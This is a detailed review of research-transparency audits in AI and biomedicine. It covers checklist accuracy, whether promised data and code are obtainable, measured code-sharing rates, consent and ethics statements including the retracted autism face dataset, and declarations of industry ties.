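*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing NeurIPS authors' answers against their submissions. Its data are from 2019, two years before the conference introduced the forerunner of its present checklist. About 40% of authors said they had provided code when they submitted, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers.

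The evidence doesn't justify treating the remaining 28.5% as false reports, as Magnusson and colleagues do when they use the rate to adjust their own figures. Reviewers may have missed a link, and some authors may have meant that they would release the code later, as Magnusson and colleagues found from comments on their own forms. Reviewers' confirmation was also a weak test, because they reported looking at the code in only 2,255 of the 5,298 responses that recorded it as provided.

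The answers to other questions contain a discrepancy that is visible without reading the papers. For 89% of submissions, authors said they described how they ran their experiments, while for 36% they called error bars, which show the uncertainty in a result, "not applicable". Both answers must appear on at least 25% of submissions (89 + 36 − 100). Error bars make sense for most experiments, so many of these authors should probably have answered "no". Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the answers as an open question.

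No comparable study of the current NeurIPS checklist seems to exist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an AI assistant that NeurIPS tried out, which looked for discrepancies between answers and papers, but only to give authors feedback. The answer "NA" will complicate any future audit. According to the instructions on the form that Patrawala and colleagues completed, it can mean either that a question is not applicable or that the information is not available. On a question about consent, the first could mean that the data involved no people, and the second that the authors don't know whether anyone asked for consent. The short justification that NeurIPS requires may show which meaning the authors intended.

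*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports a stricter check of 36 papers accepted at a smaller conference, STAI-X 2026. For each table or figure of experimental results, authors declared which command would reproduce it, how close the match should be and what was missing from the files. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran what it could, with a limit of 30 minutes per result. Human reviewers approved each complaint before it went to the authors.

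The agent and reviewers raised 20 problems in ten of the 36 papers, including missing implementations, code that failed to run and differences between code and paper. The reviewers closed all 20 after the authors made corrections or gave explanations, though they could not confirm full reproduction in every case. Ten papers is best read as a minimum, because 85 of the 133 results could not be run successfully at first. In 68 of those cases, the agent judged that the authors had nothing to fix because they had a permissible reason, such as having declared their data private or released only a demonstration.

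Dong and colleagues also tested how much the declarations affected the agent's assessments. They repeated the audit three times on the ten papers with problems, using either the completed checklists or blank ones. With the completed checklists, the agent flagged 68 of 117 assessments (58%) as needing action from authors, compared with 84 (72%) with blank ones. Authors can evidently prevent needless complaints by supplying context, but the comparison does not show which set of judgements was more accurate, and false explanations might have reduced the complaints as much as true ones.

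### Subjects the checklists leave out

Even a checklist answered accurately covers only some subjects. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and identified 22 recurring concerns about how researchers test language technology. The ACL checklist covers eight of these concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six of the same eight. Both cover reproducibility, statistical reliability and the separation of training data from test data, for example. Neither has a question on whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure, whether its reference answers are correct, or whether a higher score makes a system more useful in practice.

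These omissions may be reasonable. A checklist with 22 topics would take longer to complete, and authors already leave boxes blank on the shorter one. Reviewers can also raise the missing subjects themselves. Dhar and colleagues count generously, however, crediting a checklist if any item addresses part of a concern. They count the ACL form as covering contamination, which occurs when test data enter a model's training data. The relevant item is about experimental set-up, and its guidance is only that authors should not tune their settings on the test set. Authors can follow that advice and truthfully answer "yes" without knowing whether the model they tested was trained on the test questions.

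## When a paper says data or code are available, can they be obtained?

A reader can check a checklist answer against the rest of the paper, but to find out whether the data behind a paper exist, somebody has to request them or open the link. The best experiment with requests comes from biomedicine, so its results are a baseline for AI and not evidence about AI papers.

### Requests for biomedical data

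Gabelica (2021), in *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, examined articles that the open-access publisher BioMed Central published in January 2019. The publisher requires a data availability statement, and 3,416 articles had one. In 42% of them, authors wrote that the data were available from the corresponding author on reasonable request. Only 11% named a repository. Two years later, Gabelica emailed the corresponding author for each of the 1,792 articles that offered data on request, asked for the raw data and sent one reminder to those who did not answer. Gabelica and two colleagues also reported the main counts in a 2022 article.

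| Stage | Articles | Share of all offers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors offered data on request | 1,792 | 100% |
| The email arrived | 1,715 | 95.7% |
| The author replied | 254 | 14.2% |
| The author sent data | 123 | 6.9% |
| The data were in a reusable format | 118 | 6.6% |

Requests for data failed mostly because 1,461 authors never answered. Almost half of those who answered sent data. The five unusable datasets arrived as PDF or Word files.

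The 7% measures what this requester obtained with this much effort. Ten authors pointed to a web portal where Gabelica could have applied for the data but did not. One refused to prepare files for a requester who had no interest in the data themselves, and others may have ignored the email for the same reason. A researcher with a scientific question about the data might have obtained more. But some authors could not have shared their data with anyone. Fourteen replied that their patients' consent or their ethics committee did not allow sharing, and 12 no longer had access to the data. Where the consent form ruled out sharing, the offer was probably already wrong when it was published, because patients sign such forms before a study begins.

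Researchers who request data for a serious scientific purpose may not get an answer either. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, Nuijten describes an attempt to verify a clinical trial of mindfulness therapy. In an unusually specific statement, the trial's researchers had promised to upload the data to a named university's repository as soon as the journal accepted their paper, and to open them for any type of analysis 12 months after publication. The embargo had passed, yet nine months of emails brought no reply. Nuijten also cites her earlier study, in which 29% of the articles in PLOS journals that promised data (134 articles) did not have them available.

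Other biomedical and general figures vary with the sample. *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024) reports that requests succeeded for about 20% of 84 publications that offered data on request. About half of the authors did not answer, and 8% had email addresses that no longer worked. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) reports that 334 of 487 clinical trials had a declaration that data would be shared, while only two datasets were public on a journal's website. Data can also be shared elsewhere, so the second number is not a failure rate.

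It is also unclear whether an offer to share data makes the data easier to get. In an earlier experiment, Gabelica requested data from 619 clinical trials published in anaesthesiology journals, 24 of which had a data-sharing statement. Gabelica received data for one of those 24 (4.2%) and for 23 of the other 595 (3.9%), but the first group is too small for a firm conclusion. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*. They obtained data for two of 65 trials published before the journals adopted a data-sharing policy and for two of 65 published afterwards. Five of the later trials offered data on request, but none of their authors replied.

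### Requests to language technology researchers

Nobody appears to have repeated Gabelica's main experiment on AI papers whose authors offer data on request. In the closest study, *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018) checked all 395 full papers from the ACL's 2011 and 2016 annual meetings. Where a paper used data or code but had no working link to them, they asked its authors for the files.

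Requests to authors produced the missing code for 21 of 118 papers from 2011 (17.8%) and 51 of 141 from 2016 (36.2%). Requests for missing data succeeded about a third of the time in both years. Authors most often replied that sharing was impossible. Some had changed jobs, had used a company's private tools or had lost the files. In 17 cases, authors agreed to send code but never did.

These rates are well above Gabelica's, although the language researchers had not promised to answer requests. That doesn't show they were more willing to share. Wieling and colleagues worded their email so that recipients would expect someone to try to reproduce their paper. They searched for new addresses when old ones failed and sent the reminder to every author. They also mentioned that one sender was a past president of the ACL, so they think their success rate is probably an upper bound. Program code also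 raises fewer privacy problems than patient records.

### Why estimates of code sharing differ

AI researchers now usually publish a link to their code. When they call the code available, they can mean that a link exists, that it works, that it leads to the files they promised, or that running those files reproduces the published result. Published rates of code sharing differ largely because the researchers who measure them check for different things on this list.

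At the low end, *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19.5% of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 came with code. It counted a paper only if the abstract linked to the code-hosting site GitHub. Many authors put the link in a footnote or at the end of the paper, so the figure is a minimum.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, searched the full text of papers at five conferences from 2021 to 2025. For each paper, a language model chose the link most likely to lead to that paper's own code, a program tried to download the repository, and the model examined the files. Their counts for the three conferences that Seo and colleagues covered let readers compare several definitions of availability on nearly the same papers.

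| What counts as "code available" at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A GitHub address in the abstract (Seo and colleagues) | 19.5% |
| A probable code link anywhere in the paper (Hicsonmez and colleagues) | 84% |
| A repository that downloads (Hicsonmez and colleagues) | 62% |
| A repository with training or test code (Hicsonmez and colleagues) | 49% |

The 84% overestimates how many authors link to their own code, because the model sometimes selected a link to somebody else's tool. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of the papers they examined from 2024 mentioned a link to code, up from 13% in 2014. They did not test whether the links worked. They also searched full texts, but they covered a slightly different set of conferences and left out theoretical papers. The share was already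 rising by about four percentage points a year before NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist in 2019.

Rates also depend on the field. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,967 medical papers on models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. Only 12.2% shared code, even though every paper cited a reporting guideline for such models. Among papers from 2025, the rate was 29.7% for those that cited the guideline's newer version, which has an item on code, and 11.8% for those that cited the older one. This difference may arise because authors who follow the newer version are closer to computer science, rather than because of the item on code.

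Promises to release code later also complicate the count. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of how the software that runs language models affects their results, treats code as unavailable if the authors write only that they will release it on acceptance. If they add a specific address, the code counts as available even if they still use the future tense, so an empty repository can qualify.

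Availability also depends on when someone checks. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) answers "yes" to the NeurIPS question on open access to data and code, explaining that the code is in an anonymised zip file and will become public when the paper appears. A reviewer with the zip file could confirm the answer, but a later reader has to look for the public release. For NeurIPS 2019, Magnusson and colleagues cite a code-sharing rate of 74.4% among final versions, against about 40% at submission. The final versions exclude rejected submissions, so the two groups differ, but some authors evidently added links after review.

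### From a link to a reproduced result

Hicsonmez and colleagues found 9,819 probable code links in the 2025 papers from ICLR, ICML and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, but could not download a repository from 2,340 of them (24%). They attribute most of these failures to addresses that did not respond, though some of the links were never meant to lead to the authors' code.

Their failure rate for NeurIPS 2025 is much higher, at 41%, and boilerplate is a likely cause. The number of NeurIPS papers with no web address fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024. The standard instructions in the NeurIPS checklist, which authors now attach to their papers, include the address of the conference's code policy. A program that has to find a code link in a paper without one could easily pick that address and then record that the authors failed to share code they had never promised.

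Links in the medical papers were more reliable. Sounack and colleagues tested 420 links to sites that their software supported and could not resolve 38 (9%), typically because the repository was private, the address was mistyped or the link led to a person's profile. Sounack and colleagues may have found fewer failures because they took links from sentences about code sharing, whereas Hicsonmez and colleagues started with every address in a paper.

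A working link may not lead to code. Of the 7,479 repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded for the same four conferences, 1,655 (22%) contained neither training nor test code. Some held only a short introductory file. Others may have contained data, which may have been all their authors promised.

Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Shoulders of Giants*, selected 430 language technology papers from 2020 to 2023 whose authors said they would release data, code, a language model or a tool, and followed every link by hand. They recorded a failure if the paper had no link, the link was broken or the promised material was missing. Failures were more common for data than for code. They report that more than 30% of the papers they analysed did not publicly release material that their authors had promised.

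That figure probably overstates the problem for the field as a whole. Ranathunga and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of papers from six groups of languages, from those with the most digital resources to those with almost none, and data were more often unobtainable for languages with few resources. They also clicked each link only once, so a temporary fault counted as a failure. But they were lenient about what a repository contained, passing it if it had some files of the right type, even if most of the promised data were missing.

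Sounack and colleagues opened 382 repositories and found only two with no source code, but many of the others would be hard to use. About half (52.1%) had an introductory file that explained the purpose of the code and what it should produce. Authors listed the other software their code needed in 37.6% of repositories and specified versions in 21.6%. They included data or a sample in 37.1%.

Almost all the wordings used to announce the code (94.4%) occurred only once. One journal provided sample statements, but authors did not noticeably reuse them. A search for identical wording would therefore have found little boilerplate, although a sentence that only names a repository and gives its address would fit almost any paper once the address is changed.

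If a paper doesn't specify which software versions it used, running its code can give a considerably different result. In one of ten attempts to reproduce published results, Wieling and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with the 94.98% reported in the paper. When they switched to the newest version of the same language-processing toolkit, accuracy fell to 83.3%. A reader who had only the code and installed the current toolkit might have concluded that the paper was wrong.

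Wieling and colleagues had the authors' data and code for all ten papers. They reproduced the main results of six to within two percentage points, and only one exactly. A master's student did the work on an ordinary laptop and spent no more than eight hours on each paper, so with more time or better hardware they might have reproduced some of the other four.

Sounack and colleagues cite two much lower rates. Researchers tested the notebooks (files that combine code with its output) that accompanied a large set of biomedical articles, and 5.3% ran from start to finish. At a conference on AI for medical imaging, 22% of accepted papers had a public repository that assessors judged repeatable. The 22% is a share of all accepted papers, including those with no public code, so it doesn't measure how often shared code works.

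Coakley and colleagues tried to estimate the rate for AI research as a whole. They relied on an earlier experiment in which researchers reached the same conclusions as the original authors for six of seven papers with code and data (86%) and five of 15 with data alone (33%). In 2024, 64% of empirical papers mentioned a code link and used open data, and 27% used open data without sharing code. The remaining 9% used private data, and the estimate counts none of these as reproducible:

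estimated rate = 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

Coakley and colleagues call the 86% estimate highly uncertain. It is based on only seven papers and has a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that code is available whenever a paper mentions a link to it. If a quarter of those links didn't lead to code, and the papers containing them did only as well as those with data alone, the estimate would fall to about 55%.

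### The decline in 2025

Hicsonmez and colleagues conclude that code sharing fell at all five of their conferences in 2025, after several years of growth. The counts in their appendix support this for training code, which others need to build a model from scratch. The decline is less clear when the counts also include test code, which only runs a finished model. ICCV takes place every other year, so its earlier figures are from 2023.

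| Conference | Training or test code, previous edition | Training or test code, 2025 | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| ICLR | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| ICML | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

At ICLR and ICML, the share of papers with some code hardly changed. The 49% for NeurIPS 2025 may be too high, because it implies that far fewer repositories contained both types of code than in 2024. If the overlap had stayed the same, the share would be about 42%.

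Some of the decline may be due to delays in publishing code. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked up citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors at ICCV, held in October 2025, and NeurIPS, held in December, had had little time to publish their code. Training code availability fell most at those two conferences, by about 11 percentage points each. Delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training code also became rarer at the three conferences held earlier in the year, and authors do not always publish their code later. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention repositories still marked "code coming soon" after more than a year. Counting the 2025 papers again at the end of 2026 would show how much of the drop was temporary.

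### When authors have good reason to withhold

None of these rates should reach 100%. Patients may not have agreed to let others see their records, a licence may forbid authors to share data they bought, and some code could help an attacker. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that privacy, licensing, commercial restrictions and security can prevent sharing, and suggest that reviewers check experiment logs and results files when the code must stay private. They reject two common excuses, that nobody had time to clean up the code and that the programmer has left. They argue that if the code is too messy to show, the results may be unreliable too.

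Coakley and colleagues point out that privacy concerns about data seldom prevent authors from publishing code, yet 27% of empirical papers in 2024 used open data and shared no code. Commercial secrecy may explain some of these cases. Companies often compromise by releasing a trained model and the code to run it while keeping the training code private. Outsiders can then test the model but can't confirm how the company built it.

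Coakley and colleagues want authors who cannot share their data or code to explain why. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether something was withheld as a precaution or merely omitted, as with the unreleased code of many AI agents for penetration testing. A truthful statement would include what is missing, the real obstacle to sharing it, and what a reader can still obtain. The examples in this table are invented.

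| Situation | What authors could truthfully write |
|---|---|
| Patients did not agree to sharing | "We cannot release the 600 interviews, because participants consented to use by our team only. The scoring code and 50 artificial interviews are in the repository." |
| A licence forbids redistribution | "We may not pass on the news articles. Readers can buy the same collection from the supplier, and our list of article numbers identifies the ones we used." |
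| The code could help attackers | "We have withheld the part that carries out attacks. The test results and the code that scores them are public." |
| The authors lost the files | "The training code no longer exists. We have released the trained model, but nobody can repeat the training exactly." |

Offers of data on request can also be truthful, if access really depends on a condition such as a confidentiality agreement. Authors would then need to name the condition and who decides on access, preferably giving the address of an office, since an individual researcher may leave. In Gabelica's sample, 22 authors asked for a signed agreement before sharing, and eight of them eventually sent data. That is a far higher rate than for the offers overall, though it counts only authors who had replied.

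Another 95 articles in that sample stated that their data were not available to anyone. A count of open data would rank these articles below those of the 1,669 authors who offered data on request and then supplied nothing, even though readers of the 95 at least knew not to ask. Whether the refusals were right is harder to judge. A reader can look up the terms of a public licence, but would need to see what participants signed to check that they had not agreed to sharing.

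## What do consent and ethics-approval statements prove?

Researchers almost never publish the consent forms that participants sign, so readers depend on a few sentences in the paper. Authors may state there whether a board reviewed the study, whether any rule required a review, or whether the people involved agreed. They often state only one of these and leave readers to assume the rest.

### What a complete statement contains

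A complete statement names the board, gives the protocol number, and specifies who consented, to what use, and whether the consent covers reuse of the data. *Training and Profiling a Pediatric Facial Expression Classifier for Children*, a study of software that reads children's expressions on mobile devices, has a nearly complete one.

| Part | What the authors report | What the statement leaves open |
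|---|---|---|
| Board | Stanford University's IRB and its Privacy Office | Nothing important |
| Protocol | Number 39562 | Whether that protocol covers this study, which the board could confirm |
| Who consented | All participants in GuessWhat, which collected videos | Whether parents signed for children |
| To what use | Taking part, with the option of not sharing videos | Whether the form mentioned training a classifier |
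| Reuse | Nothing on the ten existing image sets they also used | What the people in those sets had agreed to |

The protocol number is the most important part of an ethics-approval statement for an auditor. Anyone can write that an ethics committee approved a study, but the committee can look up a protocol number and confirm or deny the claim.

Consent is harder to check. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, a paper from Sony AI, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain that consent is valid only if people have enough information, understand it and agree without pressure, and that they must be able to withdraw later. For children, they recommend asking both the guardian and the child, and leaving out any child who objects, even if the guardian consents. A bare statement that participants gave informed consent doesn't show that any of these conditions were met. Ethics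 approval is also limited, because a board can approve how a team collects faces without judging what others will do with the resulting software.

### How often authors report review and consent

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, measured how often AI researchers reported these facts when they hired crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as rating a model's answers. They searched accepted NeurIPS and ICLR papers for terms such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk" (Amazon's crowdwork platform), read the matches, and kept those that involved collecting new data from crowdworkers. For comparison, they used papers that mentioned Mechanical Turk from Springer's AI and psychology journals and from CHI, a human-computer interaction conference.

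| Papers | Number | Report ethics review | Report consent | Report pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 41% | 74% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 72% | 65% |

The AI rows include earlier years, when authors reported less. In 2021, 19% of the NeurIPS papers reported ethics review, still far below the 72% in psychology that year.

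Part of the gap comes from what the crowdworkers did. Researchers studied the workers' own behaviour in 95% of the psychology papers but only 15% of the NeurIPS papers, where most workers evaluated the output of models. Ten of the 22 behavioural papers at NeurIPS (45%) reported review, about the same as at CHI (47%), compared with five of the other 121 NeurIPS papers (4%). But the type of task does not explain the whole gap. Springer's policy for all its journals requires papers on studies of people to name the committee that approved or exempted the research. Yet among behavioural studies, 24% of its AI papers reported review, compared with 73% of its psychology papers.

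Hawkins and Mittelstadt counted what authors reported and did not ask whether a review had taken place. Authors who paid people to label pictures may have believed they needed no approval, which is reasonable given how unclear the rules are. The low reporting rates therefore show that readers could learn little about review and consent, but they don't show how many researchers broke a rule.

The wording of a question may affect what authors disclose. When NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, the share of crowdwork papers that reported pay rose from 12% to 54%, while the share that reported ethics review only went from 18% to 19%. The pay question applied to everyone who had hired crowdworkers, but the review question covered approvals only "if applicable", so authors could decide that it didn't apply to them. This explanation is tentative because there were only 34 papers in 2020 and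 48 in 2021.

These figures are dated, and newer ones do not replace them. The EMNLP 2025 checklists have a question on consent, but the published rates include papers without annotators. *Behind the Labels* (Scorţia, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on 60 datasets used in highly cited computer vision papers, found nearly 30% of the relevant information on annotation missing. It covered matters such as how researchers selected and trained annotators, but not whether the people in the pictures had consented.

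### Why scraped photographs escape review

American ethics boards review research on "human subjects", which federal rules define as living people whom a researcher interacts with or intervenes on, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Someone who downloads photographs from open web pages does not interact with the people in them, and boards generally do not treat material on public pages as private. Andrews and colleagues conclude that many ethically dubious image sets would never come before a board. They add that in 2023 the NeurIPS code of ethics required authors to follow existing review procedures only for "direct" interaction with participants.

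Authors can therefore truthfully say that they needed no approval, and many use stock wording to say it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐Augmented Morphometric Reporting for Standardized Facial Aesthetic Treatment Planning*, a study of AI-written reports for planning cosmetic treatment, Karakoyun, Kaya and colleagues explain that they used only "a publicly available, de‐identified facial image dataset", so approval and consent from the people pictured "were not required". Under the heading "Consent", they have "nothing to report". The images come from the Chicago Face Database, which has its own terms of use. If the people in it agreed to research, the paper should have said so. The same wording could describe a set of stolen photographs, and "de-identified" means little for a picture of a face. The researchers also asked physicians to rate material. They report that they anonymised the physicians'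 decisions, but not whether the physicians consented.

Answering a consent question with "Not applicable" can hide that somebody else collected the data and the authors never found out whether anyone had agreed. They could instead write: "No board reviewed this study. The photographs come from public web pages, and we have no evidence that anyone asked the people in them."

### The autism photographs

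In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces from websites, labelled half of the children autistic and half not, and uploaded the set to Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine-learning data. He could not get images of autistic children from institutions or verifiable sources, according to *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, a 2021 paper that used the set. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody can confirm any of the diagnoses without identifying the children (*Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, 2025). Nobody can ask their families for consent either while the children remain unidentified.

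A Kaggle user raised the problem in a comment. Piosenka replied that he had broken no privacy restrictions because all the images were public, and asked how one could be more ethical than by trying to foster early detection of autism. In May 2022 he wrote that Kaggle had removed the set for violating its terms of service. He later put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted copies on Kaggle. One copy grew to 3,374 images, according to the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026), in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*

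Some researchers who used the photographs said where they came from. Hosseini, Beary and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Deep Learning for Autism Diagnosis and Facial Analysis in Children* that the images came from Facebook groups and Google image searches and that nobody had checked which children were autistic. They also printed some of the faces. An editor and three reviewers handled the paper before the journal published it. The disclosure was specific and accurate, and it gave readers good reason to doubt that the families had consented, but it had no effect until the journal retracted the paper.

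Later descriptions of the dataset often contained less information. *Empirical Study of Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis Using Facial Images* (Alam, Rashid and colleagues, 2022) used two versions of the set. It called the larger one "cleaned" and credited it to Hosseini and colleagues, who had warned that they had not removed its duplicates. *Autism spectrum disorder detection using facial images* (Ahmad, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) described the set only as "a publicly accessible dataset". In January 2025 a copy with 2,940 images appeared on Mendeley Data, a research repository. Its description, in *Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection using Facial Traits* (Thillaikarasi, 2025), gives the source only as Kaggle and calls the children "participants", which suggests they had agreed to take part in something.

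The loss was uneven. *A face image classification method of autistic children* (2023) still mentions autism websites and Facebook pages, and *Application of artificial intelligence in modern healthcare* (2025) acknowledges that the pictures of non-autistic children came from web searches. But at every step, authors could truthfully write that the data were public and that they had not themselves collected anything from children. They could also cite earlier peer-reviewed papers that had used the same photographs. Neither the statements nor the citations could supply the missing consent, because only the person who first collected the images, or someone able to identify the children, could have asked for it. To check consent, an auditor therefore has to trace a dataset back to its original collection.

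### Retractions and continued use

Springer Nature learned of the set in 2025 through separate investigations into two papers. It concluded that the data were unreliable and that the images had neither ethical approval nor consent. It then searched its publications for others that used the photographs. Between 16 November and early December it retracted five, and it planned to retract 33 more. It decided to remove all but one of these 38 works, leaving only the retraction note and details such as the title and authors. Removal protects the children, but it also deletes the ethics statements, so outsiders can no longer count how many authors claimed approval, claimed an exemption or mentioned neither.

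The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite a version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). A paper can cite a dataset without training on it, so the 90 may include papers that don't need retracting. IEEE was still investigating in December 2025. Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* reports that by March 2026 IEEE had attached expressions of concern, which warn readers without retracting a paper, to 25 articles. Springer Nature had nearly finished its retractions by then, but dozens of papers from other publishers carried no notice.

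More notices followed during 2026, and publishers described the consent problem differently. Wiley's *RETRACTION* (August 2026) states that the paper by Ahmad and colleagues used and showed images of minors without consent. PLOS One's *Retraction* (2025) says it is "not clear" whether guardians had agreed. MDPI retracted several papers between August and October 2026, and its *RETRACTED* notice on Akter, Ali and colleagues (2026) says the publisher could not verify either ethical approval or guardians' consent. The cautious versions are easier to defend because, although Piosenka is very unlikely to have had every family's permission, an editor cannot prove its absence for each unnamed child.

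All three of these retraction notices also cite doubts about the diagnoses or the reliability of the data, which would undermine the results even if every parent had consented. So they do not show that missing consent alone is enough for a retraction. JMIR Publications' *Expression of Concern* (2026) mentions only the validity of the dataset.

Many authors objected. The PLOS One paper's authors responded that they had chosen the data in good faith and followed what they considered standard practice in AI and computer science. They may well have described their field accurately, since AI papers in Hawkins and Mittelstadt's samples rarely mentioned consent. But a robot-assisted therapy paper's authors accepted its retraction, according to Frontiers' *Retraction* (2026). A Springer Nature spokesperson said that the company's quality filters, which look for problems such as plagiarism, cannot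 catch a dataset like this one. Tim Kersjes, who handles such cases there, told MedPage Today that editors and reviewers would be the ones to spot it.

They have not always done so, even since the retractions. In June 2026, *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported a new autism classifier in the same Frontiers journal that had published Hosseini and colleagues. A month earlier, Frontiers had retracted at least two other papers over such photographs. Kaur and colleagues used 2,936 images, half labelled autistic, from a Kaggle copy accessed in January 2026. The 2021 paper describes a version with the same total and even split, so these are almost certainly the same children. Kaur and colleagues list the lack of information on age, gender and ethnicity as a limitation.

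### Do public photographs need consent?

Many researchers share Piosenka's view, and the American definition of human subjects partly supports it. A family that posts a picture on an open page has let strangers see it. A researcher who downloads the picture does nothing to the child, and may help other children. If every identifiable person had to agree first, nobody could study street scenes or large samples of the web. Open data also have benefits. Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity at the University of the West of England, told Dominy (2026), for *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, that locking data away is not necessarily the solution. She praised DermAtlas, an open collection of skin conditions that helps with rare diagnoses.

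The reply establishes that the pictures were visible, which nobody disputes. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that putting an image on the internet does not necessarily mean consenting to its use in research. Piosenka also attached a medical label to each face, which the families may never have published. For many children he may have inferred the label only from the website where he found the picture, and a parent who posts in an autism group might be showing an autistic child's sibling. Adding a guessed diagnosis to a public photo makes a new claim about the child, and a right to look at the photo does not cover that.

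Researchers sometimes rely on an open licence instead, which Andrews and colleagues call a misconception. A Creative Commons licence covers what others may do with the photographer's copyright, but the person in the photograph may not have agreed to anything. They point out that an Illinois law on biometric data requires consent even for public images. In European law, the regulation's recitals count photographs as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means to identify a person, so Andrews and colleagues go too far when they write that any image containing a face qualifies. Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the regulation. However, the regulation gives special protection to information about health, such as a label of autism.

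Consent also includes the right to withdraw it, which people can't exercise if they don't know they are in a dataset. Andrews and colleagues make this objection to FFHQ, a set of scraped faces whose creators let people opt out. Even if a parent deleted a photograph from an autism website today, it would remain in copies already made. Similarly, after the Duke MTMC surveillance footage was withdrawn, researchers continued to use datasets derived from it. A critique quoted in Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* called the removal "only a cosmetic response".

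Asking people for consent first takes time and limits the size of a dataset. Andrews and colleagues call the approach they recommend resource-intensive. It includes plain-language forms, separate consent from guardians, and a simple way to withdraw, which requires keeping track of whose pictures are whose. They concede that more elaborate methods, such as letting people approve each new use, may not be practical for every dataset. Computer vision researchers, by contrast, have often gathered millions of public images without asking anyone.

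Scraping the autism photographs, however, skipped work that the research needed anyway. According to Alvares, a proper test of whether facial features relate to autism requires a large, tightly controlled set of images, given with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis. Researchers who contact families for permission can ask about the diagnosis at the same time. Piosenka contacted nobody, so he had neither consent nor confirmed diagnoses.

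## Do authors declare their industry ties and their use of AI?

Authors who don't declare a company grant or the use of a chatbot usually write nothing about it or add a stock denial, so an auditor has to look for evidence outside the statement. Auditors can often identify the industry tie that a particular paper omitted from public records, such as a company's list of grant winners, a CV or an earlier paper with the company's employees. AI use seldom leaves any trace except the wording of the text, so they can only estimate how many papers in a large group contain undeclared AI use.

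### Industry authors in language technology

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) searched the author lists of 58,687 papers from ACL venues. They classified affiliations by word patterns, counting "GmbH" or "Meta" as signs of a company but not "University". They found at least one industry-affiliated author on 16,226 papers (27.65%). The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP and 18% at workshops.

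Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company-employed author as a conflict of interest, because the job could make the author's judgement less reliable, even if it doesn't. The papers all declare these jobs, since affiliations appear under the title. The method misses ties that affiliations don't show, such as a professor's Google grant, so it can't show how many ACL authors leave out a tie. Leaving one out would not necessarily break a rule, because the ACL, unlike NeurIPS and most journals, does not require a competing-interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox at submission.

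*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the largest technology companies funded about 10% of papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

### Ties missing from the declarations

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) report finding several papers that acknowledged industry funding but declared no competing interests, though they don't say how many. They also noticed that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people whom the company has funded, while a publication database contained only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged funding from Meta. This suggests under-reporting but doesn't measure it, because it compares people with papers, and some grants never lead to a paper. They guess that researchers consider their ties irrelevant rather than deliberately hide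 them.

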